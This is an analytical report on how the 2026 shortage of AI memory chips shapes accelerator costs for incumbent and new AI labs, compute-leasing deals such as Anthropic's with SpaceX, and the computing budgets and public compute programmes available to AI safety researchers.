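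He compares the two by the cost of moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data out of an accelerator's memory. The measure suits machines that run finished models, since memory speed limits how many tokens they can write. The cost is

$$\text{cost per petabyte} = \frac{\dfrac{1.5\,P}{35{,}040} + E + 0.25}{3.6 \times B \times \eta}.$$

The top line is the hourly cost used earlier for a training run, where $P$ is the accelerator's price, $E$ is the cost of electricity and 35,040 is the number of hours in four years. In the bottom line, $B$ is the memory bandwidth in terabytes per second and $\eta$ is the share of that bandwidth the accelerator achieves in practice. Once the owner has paid for the accelerator, the term with $P$ drops out.

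Nvidia's GB300 cost about $55,000 in 2026, which works out to $2.75 an hour. It moves 15.8 petabytes an hour, so each petabyte costs 17.4 cents. A paid-off H100 moves only 6.0 petabytes an hour but costs 32 cents an hour to run, or 5.4 cents a petabyte. An entrant buying GB300s therefore pays 3.2 times as much per petabyte as an incumbent running paid-off H100s.

| Year | Incumbent's cheapest chip | Entrant's new chip | Gap |
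|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | H100, 5.4 cents | GB300, 17.4 cents | 3.2 times |
| 2027 | H100, 5.4 cents | Rubin, about 10 cents | 1.9 times |
| 2029, memory back to normal | B200, 2.2 cents | Rubin's successor, 7.2 cents | about 3 times |
| 2029, shortage continues | B200, 2.2 cents | Rubin's successor, 9.3 cents | more than 4 times |

The incumbents' cost advantage over entrants narrows in 2027 because Nvidia's Rubin has twice the GB300's bandwidth and costs about 30% more. It widens again in 2029 because the B200s companies bought in 2025 will then be four years old. A B200 moves 2.6 times as much data as an H100 and costs about the same to run, so the incumbents' cost falls by almost 60%. New chips also get cheaper, but by less. Matsuoka concludes that the advantage passes from one owner of old chips to another and never reaches the entrants.

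Memory prices cause only part of the gap. The rest would exist in any market because the formula includes the price of the entrant's machine but only electricity and upkeep for the incumbent. If memory is 20% of what the entrant pays for its GB300s, as in the earlier example, the entrant would still pay 2.7 times the incumbent's cost even if memory were free. If memory is 40%, it would pay 2.1 times. In the 2029 figures, a lasting shortage raises the entrant's cost from about three times the incumbent's to about four times.

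### What the incumbent's low cost leaves out

The incumbent's figures leave out the rent an owner gives up by using its own chips, and in 2026 that rent was far higher than the running cost. In late November 2026 SpaceX was offering H200s, which are H100s with more and faster memory, at about $5 an hour. According to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, which cites SemiAnalysis, that was 23% below the market price, which was therefore about $6.50. Running the chip costs 32 cents an hour.

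Incumbents gain from the shortage as owners, whether or not they develop AI. They can spend the extra income on a training run, as a company like Google may well do, or pay it out to shareholders.

Matsuoka also assumes that accelerators are always busy. He cites a study in which the cost of a million tokens on identical H100s ranged from $0.21 to $15.25, depending on how heavily customers used them. An incumbent with idle machines can easily have higher costs per token than a busy entrant. His other assumptions are more ordinary, and he finds that changing them by 20% does not alter the conclusions. He judges renting, which is Anthropic's practice, to be the best position for an AI developer, and discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped him build the calculations and draft the paper.

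The formula fits training less well than running models because, according to Epoch AI, training is usually limited by computing speed rather than memory bandwidth. Cost per operation would still favour the incumbent. An hour of a new GB300 costs 8.5 times as much as an hour of a paid-off H100, so if the newer chip does two to three times as much arithmetic in that hour, the entrant pays 2.8 to 4.3 times as much per operation. But a frontier run needs tens of thousands of accelerators working together. An old fleet needs more chips for the same work, and those chips may differ in type and location, so an incumbent may not be able to use its cheapest hardware for its largest run.

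### The cost of a frontier run in 2030

In a separate calculation for training, Matsuoka projects that the cost of a frontier run will rise twelvefold, from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to $18 billion in 2030, even if memory returns to normal in 2028. If the shortage lasts, the cost reaches $38 billion. Most of the barrier to entry in this projection comes from how fast the leaders increase the size of their runs, since the computing in a run grows 39-fold over those four years.

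Hardware may also improve faster than he assumes. Somala, a researcher at Epoch AI, found that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the cost of an operation would fall by a third each year instead of a quarter, and a training run in 2030 would cost about $12 billion. Much of that growth came before memory prices jumped, so the rate is optimistic for the next few years.

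### One price rise, four buyers

If the price of memory doubles and sellers pass on exactly the extra cost, the $60,000 system in the earlier example would cost $72,000 under the pass-through formula.

When memory is expensive, a cloud company with its own chips pays more for each new machine, and its cost rises by a larger percentage than an Nvidia customer's. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft's forecast of $190 billion in capital spending for fiscal 2026 included about $25 billion for higher component prices. If Microsoft would otherwise have spent $165 billion, that is an increase of about 15%.

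But the machines a cloud company already owns become more valuable. By May 2026, the price of renting an accelerator for an hour had risen about 30% since the start of the year. A company renting out a million accelerators at $2.25 an hour would earn another $5.9 billion a year from a 30% increase, if its contracts let it raise every price at once. Buying 100,000 new systems would cost it only $1.2 billion more than before. Strong demand for computing caused much of the rise in rents, so expensive memory explains only part of the gain.

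A well-funded lab that rents computing, such as Anthropic, is protected only for the capacity its contracts cover. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists Anthropic's commitments as $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft. When demand for Claude outgrew this capacity, Anthropic had to buy more expensive, short-term computing at short notice. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts this spending at $5.0 billion in a single quarter, more than half of what the company spent on all computing and infrastructure in the first six months of the year. Such a lab keeps growing through a shortage but earns less on each customer. Renting has evidently not been enough for Anthropic, which plans to set up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

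A new lab has no chips or contracts from before prices rose. If it raises $1 billion for hardware, it can buy about 16,700 systems at the old price and 13,900 at the new one, so it must either use 17% less computing power to train a model or train for longer. It may also pay more than a large customer for the same chip. Until November 2026, SpaceX charged $15 to $15.50 an hour for small groups of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, while large customers such as Anthropic and Google paid roughly $10 to $12. SpaceX then cut the price for small customers to about what large customers paid.

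A new lab could try to avoid Nvidia's margin by designing its own chip. Matsuoka estimates that this would lower the price of each accelerator by 20–35%, but the lab would still buy its HBM from the same three makers and would probably wait longer for it. He judges, without using the formula, that such a venture would have a 25% chance of earning more than its cost of capital and a 41% chance of failing. He puts the chance of failure above 60% for a lab that didn't secure its memory in advance.

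The fourth buyer is a developer of open models outside the United States, such as the Chinese company Z.ai, which made GLM-5.2. Anyone can download and run an open model, so the developer does not have to own the accelerators that serve most of its users. Old chips suit small open models, but a model the size of GLM-5.2 needs about 750 gigabytes of memory before it generates any text. That takes ten H100s or three GB300s, and the ten H100s then have to pass data between them.

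A developer whose open models are run by cloud companies avoids much of the cost of expensive memory but also misses much of the income. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, Chinese open models rose from under 2% of tokens in late 2024 to more than half in early 2026. In late May 2026 Anthropic had about 11% of the tokens and 42% of the revenue, so it earned almost six times as much per token as the other developers did on average. The cloud companies that run open models make operating margins above 33% on them, and little of that profit reaches the developer.

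Chinese developers also face the American limits on HBM, and Huawei was short of HBM in autumn 2026. That shortage contradicts Matsuoka's argument in July that China's domestically made HBM puts its AI industry outside the global memory crisis. He pointed to LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen that uses Chinese memory and ranked first in the world in June 2026.

### Leasing between developers

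A lab without old chips can still use them by renting from another developer. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of its computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. In May 2026 it leased its whole Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, with more than 220,000 Nvidia accelerators, to its rival Anthropic. Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026)).

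That original deal included part of the newer Colossus 2 and covered about 325,000 accelerators in all. The rent is about $5.30 an hour for each, nearly twice the full hourly cost of a new GB300 under Matsuoka's formula. The deals have since grown. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) reports that they are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029 and will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything in December.

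Leasing lets developers use chips they don't own, but the lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic made the use of computing more concentrated. Colossus 1 is equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. Moving that much computing from SpaceXAI to Anthropic at the end of 2025 would have raised Anthropic's total by a quarter and halved SpaceXAI's. In Epoch AI's estimates, Anthropic was the third-largest user and SpaceXAI the fifth. Smaller developers can also rent, and SpaceX has leased capacity to the start-up Reflection AI, but in a shortage computing tends to go to whoever can pay the most.

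Leasing also makes Anthropic dependent on SpaceX, because either side can end their agreements with 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic could lose the first block by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May, before most of the replacement capacity is ready. After reports that Anthropic might leave in mid-2027, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said SpaceX would be happy to have the computing back. Anthropic uses the leased machines mainly to serve Claude's subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, so losing them would hurt its sales first and its training runs only indirectly.

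### Needing fewer operations

Better algorithms reduce the amount of expensive hardware a developer needs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. Doubling the price of memory adds about 12% to the cost of a training run in the middle estimate and 32% in the high estimate. At a sixfold rate, algorithmic progress offsets these increases in about three and eight weeks, respectively.

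Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Renting the computing for $10^{26}$ operations costs about $250 million at the earlier price of $2.25 an accelerator-hour, and about $720 million at the H200's price in late November. Both figures are far below Matsuoka's $1.5 billion, so his starting point is probably too high for at least one leading developer.

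Starting from someone else's open model saves even more. Matsuoka expects the saving to grow until a frontier run in 2030 costs 3,600 to 7,400 times as much as catching up.

These savings help a new lab reach a fixed level of ability, but the leaders benefit from better algorithms too, and may benefit more because they can afford more of the experiments needed to find improvements. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. So algorithmic progress easily more than offsets higher memory prices for a lab that wants to match last year's best model, but expensive memory still hurts a lab that wants to overtake Anthropic or OpenAI, because it reduces the number of experiments the lab can afford.

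### Buyers at the peak

A company that buys accelerators at the top of the market can lose more than one that never bought any. Matsuoka assumes that cheap, good-enough tokens sell for 30% more than the running cost of the oldest chips, or about 7 cents per petabyte of memory traffic, and that tokens from the best models sell for 40 cents. A GB300 bought in 2026 costs 17.4 cents. If $x$ is the share of its work that earns the higher price, it breaks even when

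$$0.40\,x + 0.07\,(1 - x) = 0.174,$$

which gives an $x$ of about 31%. He thinks 10–20% is realistic, so these buyers lose money. Buyers in 2027 need only 8–11%, because Rubin is so much faster for the price.

By November, rents had risen well above Matsuoka's assumptions. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a rent of $10.85 an hour for the B300, the accelerator in a GB300 system. That is 69 cents a petabyte, more than his price for the best models' tokens. An owner who kept the accelerator rented out at that rate would earn back its $82,500 cost, including the server and network, in about 11 months.

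The danger is a sharp fall in rents before then. The rent would have to drop by three-quarters to fall below the GB300's full cost of $2.75 an hour, and H100 rents fell by more than that between early 2024 and late 2025. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers in late November 2026. SpaceX's price cuts and Anthropic's decision not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s fit that account. But rents for the B200 and the older H100 and H200 rose in the week to 28 November, so the market had not clearly weakened.

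A collapse would hurt companies that had recently borrowed to buy accelerators, and tenants with long contracts. Anthropic's commitments of at least $518 billion are largely impossible to cancel, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Owners of paid-off chips could cut their prices and still make a profit. New labs that had not yet bought or signed anything could rent the same machines for much less, which could let some of them enter the market, but labs that had entered too early could go bankrupt. Expensive memory therefore keeps new labs out mainly while the shortage lasts.

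### Capital, power and engineering

Electric power limits what incumbents can gain from their old chips, because most data centres cannot get more of it and Rubin moves 2.2 times as much data per watt as an H100. Suppose customers pay 17 cents a petabyte and Rubin's full cost has fallen to 8.5 cents. The owner then earns 11.6 cents on each petabyte an H100 moves and only 8.5 cents on each petabyte Rubin moves. But with the same power, Rubin moves 2.2 petabytes for each one the H100 moves, and so earns 18.7 cents. The owner would do better to scrap the H100, even though it is already paid for. Matsuoka calculates that this holds at any price above about 11 cents a petabyte.

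The need for power also favours large companies, and a lab that cannot secure a site with power gains little from cheap memory. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas plants that data centres would use as their own supply. By comparison, OpenAI's whole computing fleet used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

Accelerators are also of little use to a developer that cannot make them work together. SpaceX leased out Colossus 1 after it faced delays and mismatched chips while trying to connect the site to its other data centres for Grok, its AI model (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). By November, SpaceX was earning more than half its revenue from renting computing to Anthropic and Google and had set some of its own AI projects aside, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen,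 2026). Meta had nearly as much computing as Anthropic at the end of 2025 and was paying very high salaries to attract researchers, but in May 2026 Epoch AI still described it as trying to catch up.

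## What expensive memory means for AI safety researchers

Expensive memory affects most AI safety researchers by raising the price of renting accelerators. Between October 2025 and March 2026, H100 rents rose enough that a fixed grant bought over a quarter less computing. Memory prices probably caused about half of that loss, and US trade policy caused almost none. No known study connects memory prices to safety research, so the link is inferred from rents, the hardware that common experiments need, and general surveys of academic computing.

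The researchers most exposed to high memory prices are those outside the big AI developers, in university labs, nonprofits, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and independent groups that test models for dangerous abilities. They have far less computing than the developers' own safety teams. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that gives 50% of its computing to building stronger models, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. The 5% is an assumption, but that share of Anthropic's estimated computing at the end of 2025 would be about 60,000 H100 equivalents. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, which found that a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and that 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

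### What safety research needs from computers

Many safety studies need only a model's answers, which researchers buy through a paid interface, for example to see whether the model lies under pressure. At the earlier price of $10 per million tokens, 10,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each cost $200. Tests of AI agents cost more. At a million tokens each, 1,000 tasks would cost $10,000. The company that sells the answers decides how much of any increase in memory prices to pass on.

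Open models can make this work much cheaper. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by Ornn, a company that sells data on computing prices, found in September 2026 that the cheapest suitable open model completed a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model cost. At that ratio, the $10,000 test would cost about $2,000. Open models don't help a researcher studying a particular closed model, and the best closed models in Ornn's sample still scored higher than any open one.

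Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, so they need its parameters and usually work with open models. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports the running time of one interpretability method on a single A100, an accelerator Nvidia introduced in 2020. Recording the model's internal signals on 24 million tokens took about 5 hours, and analysing 1,000 features (patterns in those signals) took about 8. Tracing the features' effects on the model's output could add 4 to 12 hours. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median A100 rent of $1.94 an hour for November, so the analysis would cost about $25 without tracing and up to $49 with it. Even at twice the rent, a university lab could repeat it dozens of times.

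Other researchers train small models with deliberate flaws, such as a hidden goal, to check whether a test can detect them. At the 16 bytes per parameter used earlier, training a model with 7 billion parameters takes 112 gigabytes, which fits on two H100s. A week on eight H100s costs about $5,300 at November's median on-demand rent of $3.92 an hour. A study that trains 20 versions this way would cost about $105,000, so higher rents could force researchers to drop some of them.

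Almost no AI safety researchers train frontier models. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI identified none that came from academia, according to Allen and Taufer. Doubling memory prices would add tens of millions of dollars to a run that these researchers already could not afford. If a safety problem appears only in training at that scale, they need a developer's cooperation to study it.

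### A $100,000 grant before and after the rent increase

According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. That cut the H100 time a $100,000 grant could buy by 28%, from about 58,800 hours to 42,600, or from nearly seven H100s running all year to fewer than five.

SemiAnalysis attributes the increase to a surge in the use of AI services and to the jump in memory prices, which in January led server makers to raise their prices by much more than the memory had cost them. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters, which left fewer accelerators to rent.

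Conventional DRAM cost about 2.8 times as much in early 2026 as in the third quarter of 2025. If that increase was passed on in full and flash prices rose as much as DRAM prices, the hourly cost of the $60,000 system in the earlier example would rise by about 17%. If rents had risen by only 17%, the grant would have bought about 50,300 hours, so by this rough estimate memory accounts for about half of the lost hours. Its share could be larger because server makers raised prices by more than their costs rose, or smaller because demand might have pushed up the rent of existing H100s anyway.

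The new rent was still lower than it had been a few years earlier. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows one-year H100 contracts at $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023. At the middle of that range, $100,000 bought about 32,800 hours, fewer than in March 2026. But the open models that researchers want to study have grown much larger since 2023.

A lab may also be unable to rent at the contract price, or at all. Small buyers are served last in a shortage and often have to rent by the hour. By March 2026 on-demand GPUs were sold out, and half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none left. Some large providers had stopped renting out single servers, which is often all a university lab wants.

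In Sarı's posted prices for November 2026, the median H100 rent was $3.92 an hour on demand and $3.26 with a reservation, so $100,000 bought about 25,500 hours on demand or 30,700 reserved. The gap is approximate because the two medians cover different providers. Posted prices also differ from the contract prices that SemiAnalysis collects, so these figures do not show that rents rose from $2.35 to $3.92.

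Researchers can save money by using older or interruptible machines. Spot rentals, which the provider can take back at any time, cost about 46% less than on-demand rentals for H100- and A100-generation accelerators. A job that saves its progress regularly can tolerate interruptions. But the older machines are getting more expensive too. Ornn found that A100 spot rents rose 20% between March and September 2026, while the share of listed A100s in use rose from 74% to 90%.

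### Holding a large open model

For a researcher who wants to study the internals of a large open model, the amount of memory is a bigger obstacle than its price. A typical academic could use four GPUs. If these were H100s, they would have 320 gigabytes of memory in total, less than half of what GLM-5.2 needs.

| Version of GLM-5.2 | Accelerators | Rent per hour, on demand, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
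| One byte per parameter, about 750 GB | 10 H100s | $39 |
| One byte per parameter, with more room for working data | 8 H200s | $37 |
| One byte per parameter, reading up to a million tokens at once | 8 B200s | $64 |
| Compressed to about 410 GB | 8 H100s | $31 |

The H200 and B200 configurations come from *GLM 5.2*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models. The compressed version comes from FriendliAI's *GLM 5.2 NVFP4*. The rents are Sarı's medians multiplied by the number of accelerators.

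At $37 an hour, $100,000 pays for about 2,700 hours on eight H200s. That is less than four months of continuous use, but more than a year of 40-hour weeks. A lab can therefore study GLM-5.2 on a modest grant if it can rent eight linked H200s when it needs them and shuts them off afterwards.

Compression cuts the memory needed by almost half, but it rounds most of the model's parameters from eight bits to four, which can change the model's behaviour. A researcher who finds something odd inside the compressed copy has to check that the original does the same. Researchers who only study a model's answers will usually find it simpler to pay a cloud company that already runs the full version.

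Expensive memory is especially awkward for interpretability research. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that mixture-of-experts models like GLM-5.2 suit this research because each input passes through an identifiable part of the network. But it adds that the cost of large clusters keeps small labs from training or running these models.

### Public computing programmes and donated access

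The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers free computing, data and models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started it as a pilot in January 2024 with companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. It was due to end in January 2026, according to GovExec (2026), but the NSF is now making it permanent. The NSF says the pilot has supported over 800 research projects and has more than 25 private partners. GovCIO Media's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub* describes it as a service for universities, nonprofits and smaller institutions, where much of the safety field works.

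Safety researchers have a fairly easy route into NAIRR. The University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024) includes a call for proposals that listed AI safety among its themes and offered 12-month awards. Proposals are under three pages long, and reviewers consider them about once a month, according to 2026 slides from the University of Southern California's research institute ISI. Awards can include hundreds of H100s or A100s for a training job, according to *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, a guide for staff at the University of California, Riverside, from its Research Computing group. They can also include credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so NAIRR can support tests of closed models as well as work on open ones.

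In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR operations centre (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The money pays for a portal, training and coordination, while partners supply the computing. Even if the whole award went on H100s at November's reserved price, $7 million a year would rent only about 245 of them. Private partners give up more income by donating computing when rents are high, so a long shortage could reduce donations just as more researchers need them.

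Other American schemes offer more computing per project but rarely fit safety work. In 2026 NERSC, a US government supercomputing centre, offered up to 10,000 hours on machines with four A100s each, worth about $78,000 at November rental prices, but only for AI in science. *AI Compute Grants in 2026*, a guide from Granted AI, which sells help with grant applications, lists Nvidia awards of up to 30,000 H100-hours for fields such as robotics and self-driving cars. It also reports that Microsoft gives some large projects up to $3.5 million in cloud computing through NAIRR.

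Britain has an AI Research Resource, which supports British researchers. The European Union runs "AI Factories" built around public supercomputers and committed about €55 million, matched by national governments, to "Antennas" that give other countries lighter access to them. This information comes from AI Compute Access, an undated guide, so the programmes' sizes may have changed.

Public computing also tends to go to universities that are already well resourced. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive American universities accounted for about 71% of users and three-quarters of computing time on shared national systems from 2014 to 2023. The NSF award that funds ACCESS, the programme that now allocates time on many of these systems, ends in 2027.

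### Does trade policy limit safety research?

A 25% US tariff on memory, if passed on in full, would add about 5% to the price of the example system and 4% to its hourly cost. At October 2025 rents, the $100,000 grant would then buy about 2,300 fewer hours, down from 58,800. Rising rents cut seven times as many hours in five months, without any tariff on separate memory chips. A tariff on whole servers would cut more hours than one on memory, unless it kept the January tariff's exemptions for research and the public sector.

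Losing a grant is far worse than paying 4% more for computing. Allen and Taufer report that the share of proposals the NSF funded fell from 26% to 19% in the 2025 fiscal year. An applicant's chance of winning therefore fell by about 27%, and the later rent increase reduced the computing a grant could buy by roughly as much. The NSF figures cover all the sciences it funds, and many safety nonprofits depend on private donors instead.

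*Resource Democratization* surveyed more than 500 AI researchers and found that they were more concerned about talent and data than about access to computing, with little difference between universities and companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that heavy users of computing worried more about access. The survey predates the 2025–26 shortage, so concern about access has probably grown since, especially among researchers who train many models.

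Studies of published papers are harder to interpret because they may miss projects that never started for lack of computing power. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that accepted papers used a median of four GPUs. This suggests that researchers can do good work with few GPUs, but four is also about what a typical academic can get. The study also found that more computing power gave some advantage but did not guarantee influence. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) came to a similar conclusion about papers at leading language-processing conferences.

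Cheaper memory would not remove the limits on independent evaluators' access to closed models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes this access in terms of how much of the model evaluators can reach, what the developer tells them about it and how much time they get. The developer controls all three, so an evaluator with a thousand H100s still cannot study a closed model's internal signals without the developer's permission.

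For research that can use them, cheaper open models have widened access more than higher memory prices have narrowed it, because a fivefold saving on each task far outweighs a 38% increase in rental prices.

Trade policy has a more direct effect on safety researchers in China. American limits on HBM and accelerators leave them competing for scarce chips with companies that can pay more. Researchers can still rent chips abroad, because a university lab would use far fewer than the threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access.
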